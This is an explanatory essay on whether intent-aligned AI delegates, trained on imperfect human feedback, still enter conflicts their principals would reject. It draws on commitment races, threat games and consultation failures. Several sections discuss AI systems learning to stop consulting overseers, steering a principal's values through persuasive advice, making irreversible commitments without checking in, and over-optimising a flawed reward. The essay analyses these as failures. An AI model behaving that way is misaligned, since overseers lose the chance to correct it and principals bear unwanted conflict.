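# Whether intent-aligned AI makes safe strategic decisions when human feedback is imperfect

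## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its principal, the person or group it acts for, wants. Much AI safety research aims to build such systems. Strategic decisions, such as whether to make a demand, how to answer a threat, or when to make an irrevocable promise, are hard to make well because their results depend on what other parties choose. An intent-aligned system can still make these decisions badly, and one likely reason is that the people who trained it misjudged them too.

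*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that must divide a contested resource. The paper is a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. In the example, each system can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 percent of the resource, but the other system can verify this only after a delay. If both lock in their demands before either can verify the other's, the demands add up to 120 percent and neither successor can back down. The result is *breakdown*, a failure to agree whose consequences can extend to destructive conflict.

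The outcome is the same even if each system is a delegate that wants only what is good for its principal. Demanding 60 percent serves a principal well as long as the other side (the *counterpart*) is still free to accept 40, and each delegate believed that it was. The delegates could have learned that belief in training from an *overseer*, the person who scores or corrects a system's behaviour. The overseer read practice negotiations in which firm demands won good shares, and scored those demands highly. When do such mistakes lead to conflict that the principals would reject? How much does the outcome depend on the quality of the feedback, and which training methods help?

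A principal may regret any lost negotiation, so "reject" needs a stricter test than regret. Jesse Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni proposed one in a three-post sequence ending with the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022; AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability). They call a conflict *unendorsed* if the principal, on reflection at the time of deployment, would not have endorsed it. The test uses the time of deployment because, by the time fighting starts, the principal may be dead, or the AI's advice may have warped their judgement and made their approval poor evidence. It also excludes unjustified wars that the principal knowingly orders, since training the AI better would not prevent them.

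### Trying, succeeding and being taught well

The definition of intent alignment goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property.

This definition concerns the AI's motives. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help H, and he lists mistakes that the assistant can make while remaining aligned. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. In his example, the assistant goes to the store for apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying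 to get what H wanted, but was mistaken about what that was. Better knowledge would make it more helpful, but not more aligned under this definition.

The delegate that locked in 60 percent may be in the same position as the apple buyer, with much more at stake. It may have lacked the competence to work out that its counterpart had the same opportunity and the same reason to take it. Or it may have been able to work out the danger, but its trainers had taught it badly, rewarding firmness and marking down any pause to check across thousands of scored examples. Using a more capable model may be enough to fix a lack of competence, but bad teaching can persist in a very capable model, which may learn the wrong lesson more thoroughly.

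In a trained model, it is hard to tell the effects of bad teaching from bad motives. A delegate that falsely believes early commitment serves its principal is aligned but mistaken, while one that has come to favour early commitment for its own sake, whatever the principal wants, is misaligned. Both would lock in the 60 percent. Christiano concedes that his definition is very imprecise, and he warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective it was trained on, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans mostly pursue other things. The two delegates may behave differently in one way, because an aligned system also tries to find out what its principal wants and should ask when a decision is important enough to justify the interruption. But Christiano notes that it can misjudge that too.

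### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text, an objective that does not specify how it should behave towards a user. Developers then train it on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of this method, which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

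They hired 40 contractors who did well on a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A second network, the *reward model*, learned from these rankings to predict which response a contractor would prefer, and it expresses this prediction as a single score for each response. In the last step, the model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's responses.

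*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people compare responses because their absolute scores are inconsistent. The earlier experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had labelers pick the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. The usual formula for the reward model gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward. The gap between two rewards therefore reflects how *often* people prefer one response to the other, but not how much was at stake each time, unless labelers find a way to let the stakes change their choice. This hardly matters for most requests, but it matters a good deal in bargaining, where a strategy can do slightly better on most days and ruin its owner on one.

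The method does produce answers that people like. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they do not equate those preferences with human values at large. Their prompts were mainly requests to write, answer, brainstorm or chat, and their breakdown has no category for negotiation. But the trained model also followed some instructions in languages that were very rare in its training data, so habits learned on ordinary requests can evidently carry over to unfamiliar ones. A model may therefore bring habits to a negotiation that no labeler ever scored in that setting.

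Laboratories in 2026 combine human comparisons of responses with written principles for the model's conduct and comparisons made by AI raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested replacing human raters with AI raters on summaries and assistant dialogue. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, laboratories use the result as the reward. This method suits bargaining poorly because, although a program can add up what a delegate won in a simulated negotiation, the total is informative only to the extent that the simulated counterpart is realistic.

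### Bargaining, threats and commitments

A *bargaining problem* is a situation in which the parties gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve, has the same tension in its simplest form. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives it these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

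| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go ahead | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

There are two stable outcomes in which one driver yields and the other goes ahead, and neither could gain by changing course alone. Each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, and with these numbers each goes ahead one time in ten. They then crash once in a hundred meetings, although neither has reasoned incorrectly.

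Clifton considers three explanations, from the political scientist James Fearon, for why sensible parties might fight when a settlement would leave both better off. The parties may be unable to commit themselves to the terms of a settlement, they may have private information, for example about their own strength, and reason to misrepresent it, or the thing in dispute may be indivisible. Clifton thinks the third explanation is weak, for a reason he takes from Robert Powell. Suppose a territory is worth d to each of two countries, one of them has probability p of winning a war, and war reduces each side's payoff by c. Fighting is then worth pd − c to that country and (1 − p)d − c to its rival. If they agree on p, they can instead hold a lottery for the territory with the same odds, which is worth pd and (1 − p)d, so each is better off by c. That leaves commitment problems and private information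 as the main explanations, and neither is easy for an outsider to see in the transcript of a negotiation.

A *threat* is a declaration that one party will harm another unless the other complies. Carrying it out usually harms the threatener too, so the target has reason to doubt it. A *commitment* is a step that binds a party's later choices, and it is credible if the counterpart can be sure of it. A credible commitment to carry out the threat removes the target's doubt. In the game of Chicken, a driver can commit to not swerving by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI system could do something similar by deploying a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit.

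Commitments can be useful. Enforceable contracts let strangers trade, and two AI systems could each promise to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same promise. Commitments become a problem because going first is an advantage. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats and readily make them, so whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does, and each wants to commit as early as possible. This is a *commitment race*. "Early" refers more to what each party has learned than to when it acts. An agent that already knows of its counterpart's commitment will adapt to it, while an agent that has not yet learned of it can still bind itself. Each party therefore has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done, and both may commit without knowing that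 the other has too, which is how both delegates came to demand 60 percent.

One objection is that a clever agent would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo grants that agents will weigh the value of further thought, but replies that the race pushes them to stop thinking sooner than would be best for all of them. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but people cannot bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. Greater openness between the parties does not clearly solve it. Clifton points out that close monitoring can reveal a rival's commitment before an agent makes its own, but a commitment is only worth making if the rival can see it, so monitoring can also encourage commitments.

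### What makes feedback naive

*Naive feedback* is feedback from an overseer who misses strategically relevant facts. Even an overseer who is careful, honest and good at judging essays can give it. Four defects matter here, and they can occur together.

One flaw in human feedback is that overseers can ignore rare breakdowns. In the random equilibrium of Chicken, an overseer who reviews twenty meetings will see no crash about four times in five. Even an overseer who sees the crashes can favor the worse strategy. Suppose the other driver goes ahead one time in five. Going ahead then earns 1 in four meetings out of five and loses 10 in the fifth. That averages −1.2, compared with −0.2 for yielding. But an overseer who compares the two choices meeting by meeting will prefer going ahead in 80 percent of them. Each of those preferences is correct for its own meeting, yet a reward model fitted to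 them will give going ahead a higher score than yielding.

An overseer can also judge a single response when they should judge the policy, the general way of responding. Imagine a counterpart that has credibly threatened to destroy something worth 100 unless it receives 10. Once the threat has been made, paying looks like the better response, so an overseer who scores only that reply (*action-level feedback*) will favour it. But a delegate that is known to pay will face more threats. With *policy-level feedback*, the overseer takes this into account by scoring the way of responding together with the situations it brings about. An overseer giving action-level feedback can just as easily overrate firmness. A bold demand looks good in a conversation where the counterpart happened to give way, but a delegate that habitually makes bold demands gives its counterparts a reason to commit to their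 own demands first.

An overseer who thinks in terms of policies can still misjudge the counterpart. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullying. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully. An overseer who takes one standard of fairness for granted would have approved of either system. Overseers may also underestimate how far ahead a counterpart thinks. Clifton cites experiments in which people assume that others reason fewer steps ahead than they do.

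Feedback may share the model's blind spots, and this defect is the hardest to detect. If neither the overseer nor the model has thought about the delay before a commitment becomes visible, the scores cannot correct the omission. Comparing responses makes this worse because a labeler can choose only among those offered. If they all lock in a demand immediately, the labeler cannot reward waiting. More labels do not help when everybody overlooks the same thing. AI raters may not help much either if they come from the same family as the model and learned about bargaining from the same text.

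### Where the question comes from

Clifton's agenda, published in January 2020, deals with conflict involving AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of it concerns the theory of commitment and bargaining between AI systems. Clifton also considers humans in the loop, and argues that where people direct or train such systems, their responses will determine how opportunities for cooperation and conflict turn out. He asks when people come to believe an AI's commitments, how quickly they use a commitment device if they have one, and whether they behave differently when the stakes are high. He also suggests that a manual for overseers might include instructions on bargaining in a crisis.

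In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 sequence, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked a narrower question, whether success at intent alignment would prevent unendorsed conflict without work aimed specifically at conflict. They argued that it might not. They took up the idea of a manual again, this time to tell overseers how to train their systems to avoid failures of cooperation. The empirical work they called for and thought tractable included studying the feedback that people give AI systems in conflict situations and how to improve it.

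DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. It also proposes testing whether existing models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when the user has asked for such a commitment.

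## The argument that good intentions are not enough

The two delegates that each locked in 60 percent were trying to serve their principals. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the opening post of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 sequence, bears on whether to expect more cases like theirs. In it, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask when research aimed specifically at conflict would be redundant. It might be if capable AI systems always avoided fights that harmed them, or if intent alignment by itself prevented unendorsed conflict. They doubt both.

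### Why capable systems might still fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post, Clifton calls a conflict costly if every party would have preferred another outcome. Intelligent parties ought to look for that outcome, and AI systems may have better ways of reaching it than people do. Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves to check what commitments each has made. They could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Tools like these would remove much of the secrecy and distrust that Fearon blamed for wars between states.

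The systems may not have the tools in time. Designing a more transparent successor could be slow, and a system that stopped to do it might fall behind a rival. Clifton also thinks that systems could become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or read a counterpart's inner workings. Early systems would then be little better than humans at these problems. Some facts about a party's willingness to fight may be too complex to disclose or verify at all, though his example is a meeting between whole civilisations in the far future.

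One cause of conflict remains even with perfect tools, because parties sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to. In the game of Chicken, this can go wrong even when both drivers reason correctly. Suppose each driver thinks the other has a 5 percent chance of going ahead. With the payoffs given earlier, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, while yielding is worth −0.05. Both therefore go ahead and lose 10. Any estimate below 10 percent leads to the same choice. Each driver calculated correctly from a bad estimate, which a delegate can easily pick up in training if its practice counterparts nearly always yielded.

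Clifton suggests that agents could soften such clashes with fallback commitments to try a further bargaining procedure before fighting if their demands prove incompatible. He also warns that better commitment devices may increase total losses, because parties may commit to carrying out threats more often when those threats are more credible.

### The two conditions

Successful alignment would remove many causes of conflict. For example, an AI that learned a preference for fighting from its training data, against its developers' wishes, is misaligned. To identify the remaining causes, the third post from the Center on Long-Term Risk uses alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's distinction between intent alignment and *capability robustness*, which means that a system still performs well by its own standards once deployed. A system with both properties avoids doing anything its principal would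 consider catastrophic, so an intent-aligned system that gets into unendorsed conflict must have fallen short in some capability.

The authors arrange the possibilities in a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Two conditions have to hold together:

- The AI lacks some skill needed for cooperation, or it misunderstands what its principal prefers in matters of cooperation.
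- Consultation with the overseer does not prevent the conflict.

The delegate that never considered the delay before commitments become visible lacked a skill. An AI can also misunderstand its principal's preferences, at two levels. It may be wrong about how bad a particular conflict would be for the principal, who might gladly give up a fifth of the resource to avoid any risk of war. It may also be wrong about how the principal wants to approach bargaining in general, such as whether to settle on a standard of fairness before learning what other parties consider fair.

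Preferences of this kind are hard to infer from behaviour. A principal who turns down a reasonable offer may dislike the terms, or she may wrongly expect a better offer later. She may also assume that whatever the other side gains she must lose, a common negotiating mistake known as the fixed-pie error. Clifton points out that an AI learning from her choices has to account for such biases and for her beliefs about the other parties. Otherwise, it may conclude that she would rather fight than accept such terms.

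Naive feedback can leave a model with poor strategic judgement or a wrong idea of what its principal values. An overseer may score a firm reply highly because they have wrongly forecast what the counterpart will do. The model could learn that forecast, or it could infer that its principal values firmness. Its behaviour may look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better information about counterparts would correct the forecast, but might not change the model's belief about its principal's values.

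### Which conflicts count as unendorsed

The definition is meant to cover two situations in which simply asking whether the principal approves of the conflict at the time the AI decides to fight would give the wrong answer.

One way good intentions can fall short begins with a mistake in design. For example, two principals might deploy AI systems to protect their interests, with neither system able to inspect the other or make a binding conditional promise. Years later, each must either keep the peace or strike. Peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a principal consulted at the last minute could correctly advise her AI to strike.

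But she would have rejected the design that put her there. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes earlier research showing that programs that can read each other may escape such dilemmas through conditional commitments, which here would give both sides a payoff of 3. If the principals had thought about this at deployment, they would have chosen systems with that ability. On this argument, the war counts as unendorsed, even though each decision to attack was sound when the AI made it.

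In the other situation, the principal changes. An AI advises someone for years and, without intending to manipulate her, keeps drawing her attention to her rivals' bad faith. She becomes unforgiving, and when the AI asks whether it should carry out a threat, she says yes and means it. Her approval is not enough, because the test depends on what she would have endorsed when the AI was deployed. That seems right in this case, but people also change their minds for good reasons, and the definition gives no procedure for telling those changes from ones like hers. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that its notion of endorsement is vague and says it will try to keep to examples where the verdict is obvious.

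The posts also differ slightly in wording. The opening post describes decisions that *none* of the AIs' principals would endorse, while the later post covers a single principal and her AI. A war that suits one side's principal and horrifies the other's would count as unendorsed only under the later post's wording.

The claim differs from a more familiar worry about intent alignment. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that people want incompatible things, and that AI systems faithful to them would act on those differences too quickly for any human process to resolve them. The essay recommends aligning AI with values that a society has determined democratically. Its argument applies only to principals whose aims really conflict, while Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's also covers principals who would both have been happy to settle.

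### Six ways for consultation to fail

An aligned system has good reason to check with its overseer before it starts a fight, so the argument depends heavily on the second condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers six cases where checking would not help, and naive feedback makes some of them much more likely than others.

A catastrophe could kill an AI's overseers or cut them off from it, leaving the AI to act on whatever understanding it already had. Poor feedback would matter then because nobody would be left to correct what the AI had learned, though it does not make such a catastrophe more likely.

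An AI may have no time to consult people, for example in a "flash war" between AI systems. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the general point that AI systems communicate and decide faster than human institutions can. People may also give up that time themselves. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagined company boards that let automated chief executives act without checking in, because rival companies are doing the same. Paul Christiano objected that an aligned chief executive would sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have given permission to move faster, and that the AI would be following this instruction when it made trade-offs the board disliked. Training can also discourage an AI from consulting people. Most interruptions turn out to be unnecessary, so an overseer who penalizes each one as a nuisance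 teaches the AI to stop asking, including on the rare occasion when asking would have prevented a breakdown.

The AI may have shifted the overseer's values, as with the unforgiving principal. Feedback contributes to this if overseers reward advice for being agreeable or persuasive. An AI trained that way may be good at getting overseers to approve its own mistaken view of the conflict.

The AI may be falsely confident that it knows the answer, and this problem is the one most closely connected with naive feedback. When nearly all labelers prefer the firm reply, their scores do not show whether they know the subject or share a blind spot. If the AI mistakes their agreement for knowledge, it has no reason to ask questions.

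The principal may have delegated to the AI in order to commit itself to its demands. When a negotiator can call her employer, the other side knows she can always ask for approval to make a better offer. Sending an AI that cannot consult the principal makes the demands more credible, and allowing consultation would remove that advantage. Overseers who have mostly seen commitments succeed will favor this arrangement, and so will an AI that learned from their scores.

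Finally, an earlier design choice may leave no useful decision to make. In that case, even if the AI asks and the overseer understands the problem, attack is still the best remaining option because neither side can make a credible promise. Scores on individual replies contribute little to this problem as long as human engineers choose the design. They would matter more if an AI designed its successor and had learned from its overseers to prefer speed to transparency.

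None of the six quite covers a simpler failure, in which the overseer is alive, has time and has kept her values, but repeats the mistaken answer she gave in training. If the AI asks whether it may demand 60 percent, she remembers that firm demands do well and agrees. The resulting conflict is still unendorsed if she would have refused on reflection, once she understood the delay. Consulting her protects against errors she does not share, and may protect against some she does share if the AI's question brings out the missing fact. She would probably answer differently if the AI asked, "May I make a demand that I cannot withdraw, before I can see whether the other side has done the same?", but an AI that can ask this already understands most of the danger.

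### The case for optimism

The paper accepts the main objection to its conclusion, that an aligned AI should ask before taking any irreversible step. Most of the six failures require unusual circumstances, such as the overseer's death or a war fought in seconds. If AI systems act slowly enough for people to follow and keep their overseers informed, the overseers would stop many mistaken plans when first asked about them.

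Another argument for optimism, made by a participant in a discussion of Critch's scenarios, is based on how an AI learns to bargain. The participant described two systems whose goals are 90% human values and 10% control of resources. If training has taught them to play equilibrium strategies against each other, and the only equilibrium is ruthless competition, they could make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is nearly aligned. The participant thought that a system guided by human approval would instead bargain in whatever way it predicted people, perhaps with AI assistance, would rate highly. It would not play the destructive equilibrium, because people would not approve of it. Its bargaining skill should also grow with its general ability, which makes obvious blunders by very powerful systems unlikely.

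This is a good argument against one picture of AI conflict, in which systems follow a fixed strategic rule to the end whatever anyone thinks of it. How much it helps with naive feedback depends on what people are asked to approve. Nobody would approve a policy described as "both sides commit blindly and destroy the resource", but an overseer may well approve a firm opening demand, then a device that makes the demand binding, and then using the device before the other side does the same, since each step looks sensible by itself. A system that gets feedback on individual actions can therefore reach the destructive outcome through choices that people rated highly. The argument works much better for a system that predicts what people would say about the whole policy after seeing its consequences, though somebody still has to foresee those consequences.

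### Leaving the problem to later AI

People might not need to solve these problems themselves. If aligned AI systems become excellent researchers, they could work out how to bargain safely and tell their principals. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made this case in reply to Critch. She argued that once each AI is aligned with its own user, people can ask those systems to design cooperative AI, even if the systems are not yet cooperative themselves. The systems would also have an incentive to become cooperative, because a system that can make reliable deals benefits when it meets others that can. Even a small chance that its peers will become cooperative may make the change worthwhile. Kosoy found it plausible that cooperation would reduce to the problem of aligning one AI with one person, but she wanted more research before anyone relied on this.

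A comment on *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* gives a similar reason for hope about values. An aligned AI could help a thoughtful and altruistic team reach conclusions that would otherwise take them much longer to reach through reflection. In bargaining, this would let principals do this reflection before they choose a strategy. The commenter was more worried about a world in which powerful aligned AI is widely available, including to groups that are neither thoughtful nor altruistic.

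*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* takes the opposite view. It argues that aligning AI systems does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them, and that people cannot safely leave the systems to solve this problem. It says developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them. Developers could, for example, agree to build separate but compatible systems, although the paper does not consider success guaranteed.

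The main reply to deferral is that some decisions cannot wait. In a commitment race, the harmful choices are likely to come early, when AI research assistants have barely begun their work. An AI could be able to make a binding demand before it understands why it should not. Clifton therefore argues that people do not have to solve bargaining theory in advance, but should give the first aligned systems a good enough starting point that further thought improves their approach. A bad starting point could lead these systems to lock in a catastrophic commitment or could distort their later thinking. Early commitments can also close off remedies, which *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* calls "lock-out". The agenda suggests that understanding the assumptions behind safe Pareto improvements better would help people decide when to commit to them.

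Time pressure is a problem even for research that people could in principle hand over to AI. One practical failure that *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists is having a basic aligned system but too little time to get enough work out of it. Time pressure could also weaken the incentive to become cooperative that Kosoy describes, because a system may have to fall behind its rivals while it rebuilds itself.

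Imperfect feedback is also a problem for deferral, because the assistants that study bargaining would have learned about it partly from the overseers whose judgement is in question. This may do little damage if the assistants prove theorems or run simulations, where errors tend to show up. It could do more if they advise on which demands are reasonable, since people would again judge the advice by whether it seemed right to them.

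The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes to the optimists that aligned assistants may be able to do much of the research that people would otherwise do now. It concludes that researchers should postpone questions that can wait and prioritize working out how to use such assistants to reduce the risk of conflict. That is a sensible division of labour, and it leaves fairly little to do now, chiefly work on preventing early and irreversible mistakes.

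### Human judgement in unfamiliar situations

Both consultation and deferral assume that people will judge well if they have enough time and good advice. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, questions this. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and someone who searches for such inputs can make them fail badly. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People's values may lead them to sensible judgments in a small range of familiar situations and to almost random ones outside it.

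An aligned AI could take people outside that region without meaning to. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or answer a sincere request for advice with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. Dai argues that an AI trying to discover what people want most could in effect be searching for the inputs on which their judgement fails. Negotiation between AI systems is likely to raise many unfamiliar questions. For example, few people have reliable intuitions about promises that bind every future copy of an agent.

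Asking for help then becomes risky, because the AI in Dai's account faces choices it cannot settle alone and does not know how to ask its principal about them without distorting her values. If it is very cautious, it may fail to act or accept a series of poor options because they seem safe, but with less caution it may corrupt the values of the person it is trying to help.

One critic answered that people can reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange, and that human reasoning has worked well in settings very different from those in which it evolved. Dai granted that friendly people with enough time to talk might eventually reach correct judgements. But he thought explicit reasoning could be wrong for long periods, and that intuition and argument sometimes err in the same direction. In a fast-moving crisis, the correction could come too late.

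Christiano accepts that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He describes his remaining difference with Dai as a "mild quantitative disagreement" about which problems are more important and easier to make progress on. He continues to work on intent alignment because he thinks he has a comparative advantage there.

Christiano also separates two roles that people play. During training, they supply the judgements that an AI learns to reason from. Intent alignment depends on those judgements, so developers have to train the people to make fewer errors and use their judgements in ways that tolerate the errors that remain. After deployment, people are the users whose wishes the AI serves, and nobody can replace them with better-trained supervisors. For users, he recommends research on how to deliberate well, AI systems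 that help people clarify what they want, and institutions that protect them from harmful pressure.

Naive feedback on bargaining belongs to the training role, so by Christiano's account it is part of the problem that intent alignment has to solve. Yet he has said that his best-known training proposal, in which people supervise an AI with help from other AI systems, is meant to avoid intentional catastrophic actions, not catastrophic mistakes. An honest delegate that locks in 60 percent because its overseers liked firmness is making a mistake, so the proposal is not meant to prevent this failure.

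Dai and Christiano differ over how much human error matters in practice, and the fault tree cannot settle that either. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its framework as a map of logical possibilities and expects the real disagreements to be about the likelihood and scale of different conflicts. The argument shows that intent-aligned systems can end up in unendorsed conflict, and under what conditions, but not how often. Estimating that would require knowing how often an AI makes a serious error about cooperation and how often consultation then fails to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes such an error in 10 percent of high-stakes decisions. If consultation independently misses 10 percent of those errors, one decision in a hundred goes wrong. If the errors all come from a blind spot that the AI's overseers still have, consultation catches almost none of them, and close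 to ten in a hundred go wrong. The tenfold difference comes entirely from whether the person the AI consults knows something that the people who trained it did not.

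## What formal models say that feedback teaches

The fault tree shows where bad teaching could lead to an unendorsed conflict, but it contains no quantities. Simple models can add some. They specify what an overseer sees and how the overseer scores it, which lets us derive what a system that maximises the score will do. They can show how large an error in the feedback has to be before it changes the system's behaviour, but not how common such errors are, because the modeller chooses the payoffs.

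### A demand that usually succeeds

In a hypothetical negotiation over 100 units of a resource, a delegate that demands 50 always gets it. A delegate that demands 60 usually gets it, but with probability p the talks break down, and the principal gets nothing and loses a further 940. On average, demanding 60 is worth 60(1 − p) − 940p, or 60 − 1,000p, which is more than 50 only if p is below 1 percent.

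Now suppose the overseer scores a breakdown as zero, as if the missed deal were the only loss. They then value the higher demand at 60(1 − p) and prefer it whenever p is below 1/6.

| Chance of breakdown | Value of demanding 60, as the overseer scores it | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 59.7 | 55 |
| 2% | 58.8 | 40 |
| 5% | 57 | 10 |
| 15% | 51 | −90 |

At 5 percent, the overseer scores the two options at 57 and 50, but their true values are 10 and 50. The scores also change little as the danger grows. Between 2 and 15 percent, the first option's true value falls by 130, while the overseer's estimate of it falls by less than 8.

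The overseer does not need to know the further loss exactly. If they estimate it at c instead of 940, they prefer to demand 60 while p is below 10/(60 + c). When p is 5 percent, they prefer 50 if c is above 140, so an overseer who recognises only 15 percent of the real loss still teaches the right demand. When p is 2 percent, c has to exceed 440, nearly half the real loss. Overseers therefore need to be more accurate when breakdowns are rarer. Better feedback also has an abrupt effect in this game. When p is 5 percent, an overseer who raises their estimate from 0 to 130 still prefers 60, but one who raises it from 130 to 150 switches to 50.

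An overseer who knows how much a breakdown would lose the principal may still misjudge how often breakdowns happen. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 percent, they would have to watch about 300 firm demands without a breakdown. p can also change after training. Suppose practice counterparts rarely hold out, so p is 0.5 percent and demanding 60 is better. After deployment, counterparts who have heard about these delegates start committing to demands of their own, and p rises to 5 percent. The overseer's scores were correct during training, but the delegate learned from them to make a demand that now loses the principal 40 units per negotiation on average.

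These calculations assume that training produces whichever demand the overseer scores higher. They leave out reward over-optimisation, in which a model finds behaviour that scores well under a flawed reward but that no overseer would have approved.

### Conceding to threats

In a second invented game, a counterpart can threaten the delegate's principal. If the delegate concedes, the principal loses 40 and the counterpart gains 40. If the delegate refuses and the counterpart carries out the threat, the principal loses 100 and the counterpart loses 10.

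Action-level feedback again favours conceding, although a delegate known for conceding attracts more threats. If the delegate refuses a share r of threats, each threat gains the threatener 40(1 − r) − 10r, or 40 − 50r, on average. This is positive only if r is below 80 percent. If counterparts weigh gains and losses this way and know that a delegate refuses more than 80 percent of threats, they don't threaten it, and its principal loses nothing. Action-level feedback cannot teach a delegate to refuse this often, because each refusal scores 60 less than conceding would have.

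Teaching the delegate to always refuse can also go wrong. Some counterparts may threaten and carry out their threats whatever the delegate does, perhaps because they committed themselves before learning its policy. If they make up a share m of all counterparts, a delegate that always refuses loses an average of 100m per encounter. One that always concedes loses 40, because every counterpart then has a reason to threaten. Always refusing is therefore better only while m is below 40 percent. A delegate that refuses just over 80 percent of threats does a little better than one that always refuses. It deters the same counterparts but loses about 88 instead of 100 to each one it cannot deter, so it outperforms always conceding until m reaches about 45 percent.

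To score policies, an overseer therefore needs an estimate of m, which a single conversation can't provide. The overseer also needs to know whether counterparts can see the delegate's policy, because a refusal rate deters threats only if counterparts know about it. Surrogate goals are meant to avoid the choice between conceding and refusing by redirecting threats towards something harmless.

Outcome feedback does not necessarily help either. If delegates practice against simulated counterparts that make threats at a fixed rate, those that concede lose 40 per threat and those that refuse lose 100, however many rounds the developers average over. A delegate can learn the value of deterrence from results only if its practice counterparts react to its past behavior.

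### Whose reasoning prevails

In both games, the delegate adopts the overseer's judgement. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) worked out when this should happen. He considered an agent that picks whichever action will earn the highest score from an overseer. This is a simplified model of reinforcement learning, in which developers use a reward to train a model by trial and error. The overseer sees the action, and perhaps some of what followed, and scores it by how much utility they estimate it achieved.

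The two main ways to make this estimate give different results in "Newcomblike" problems, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines as cases where an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. In the original example, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box. In Oesterheld's version, the predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

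*Evidential decision theory* treats your choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. If you take only that box, it is probably full, and you can expect $900,000 on average. If you take both, you can expect $101,000. *Causal decision theory* counts only what your choice causes. Your choice can't change whether the money is in the box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. An evidential reasoner maximises E[U | a], the expected utility given that the agent takes action a. A causal reasoner maximises E[U | do(a)], the expected utility if something outside the situation set the action to a and left everything earlier unchanged.

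The overseer can use either formula to calculate the score, and the agent can use either to predict it. When they use different ones, the result depends on what the overseer sees:

| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent, causal overseer | Takes one box | Takes both |
| Causal agent, evidential overseer | Takes both | Takes one box |

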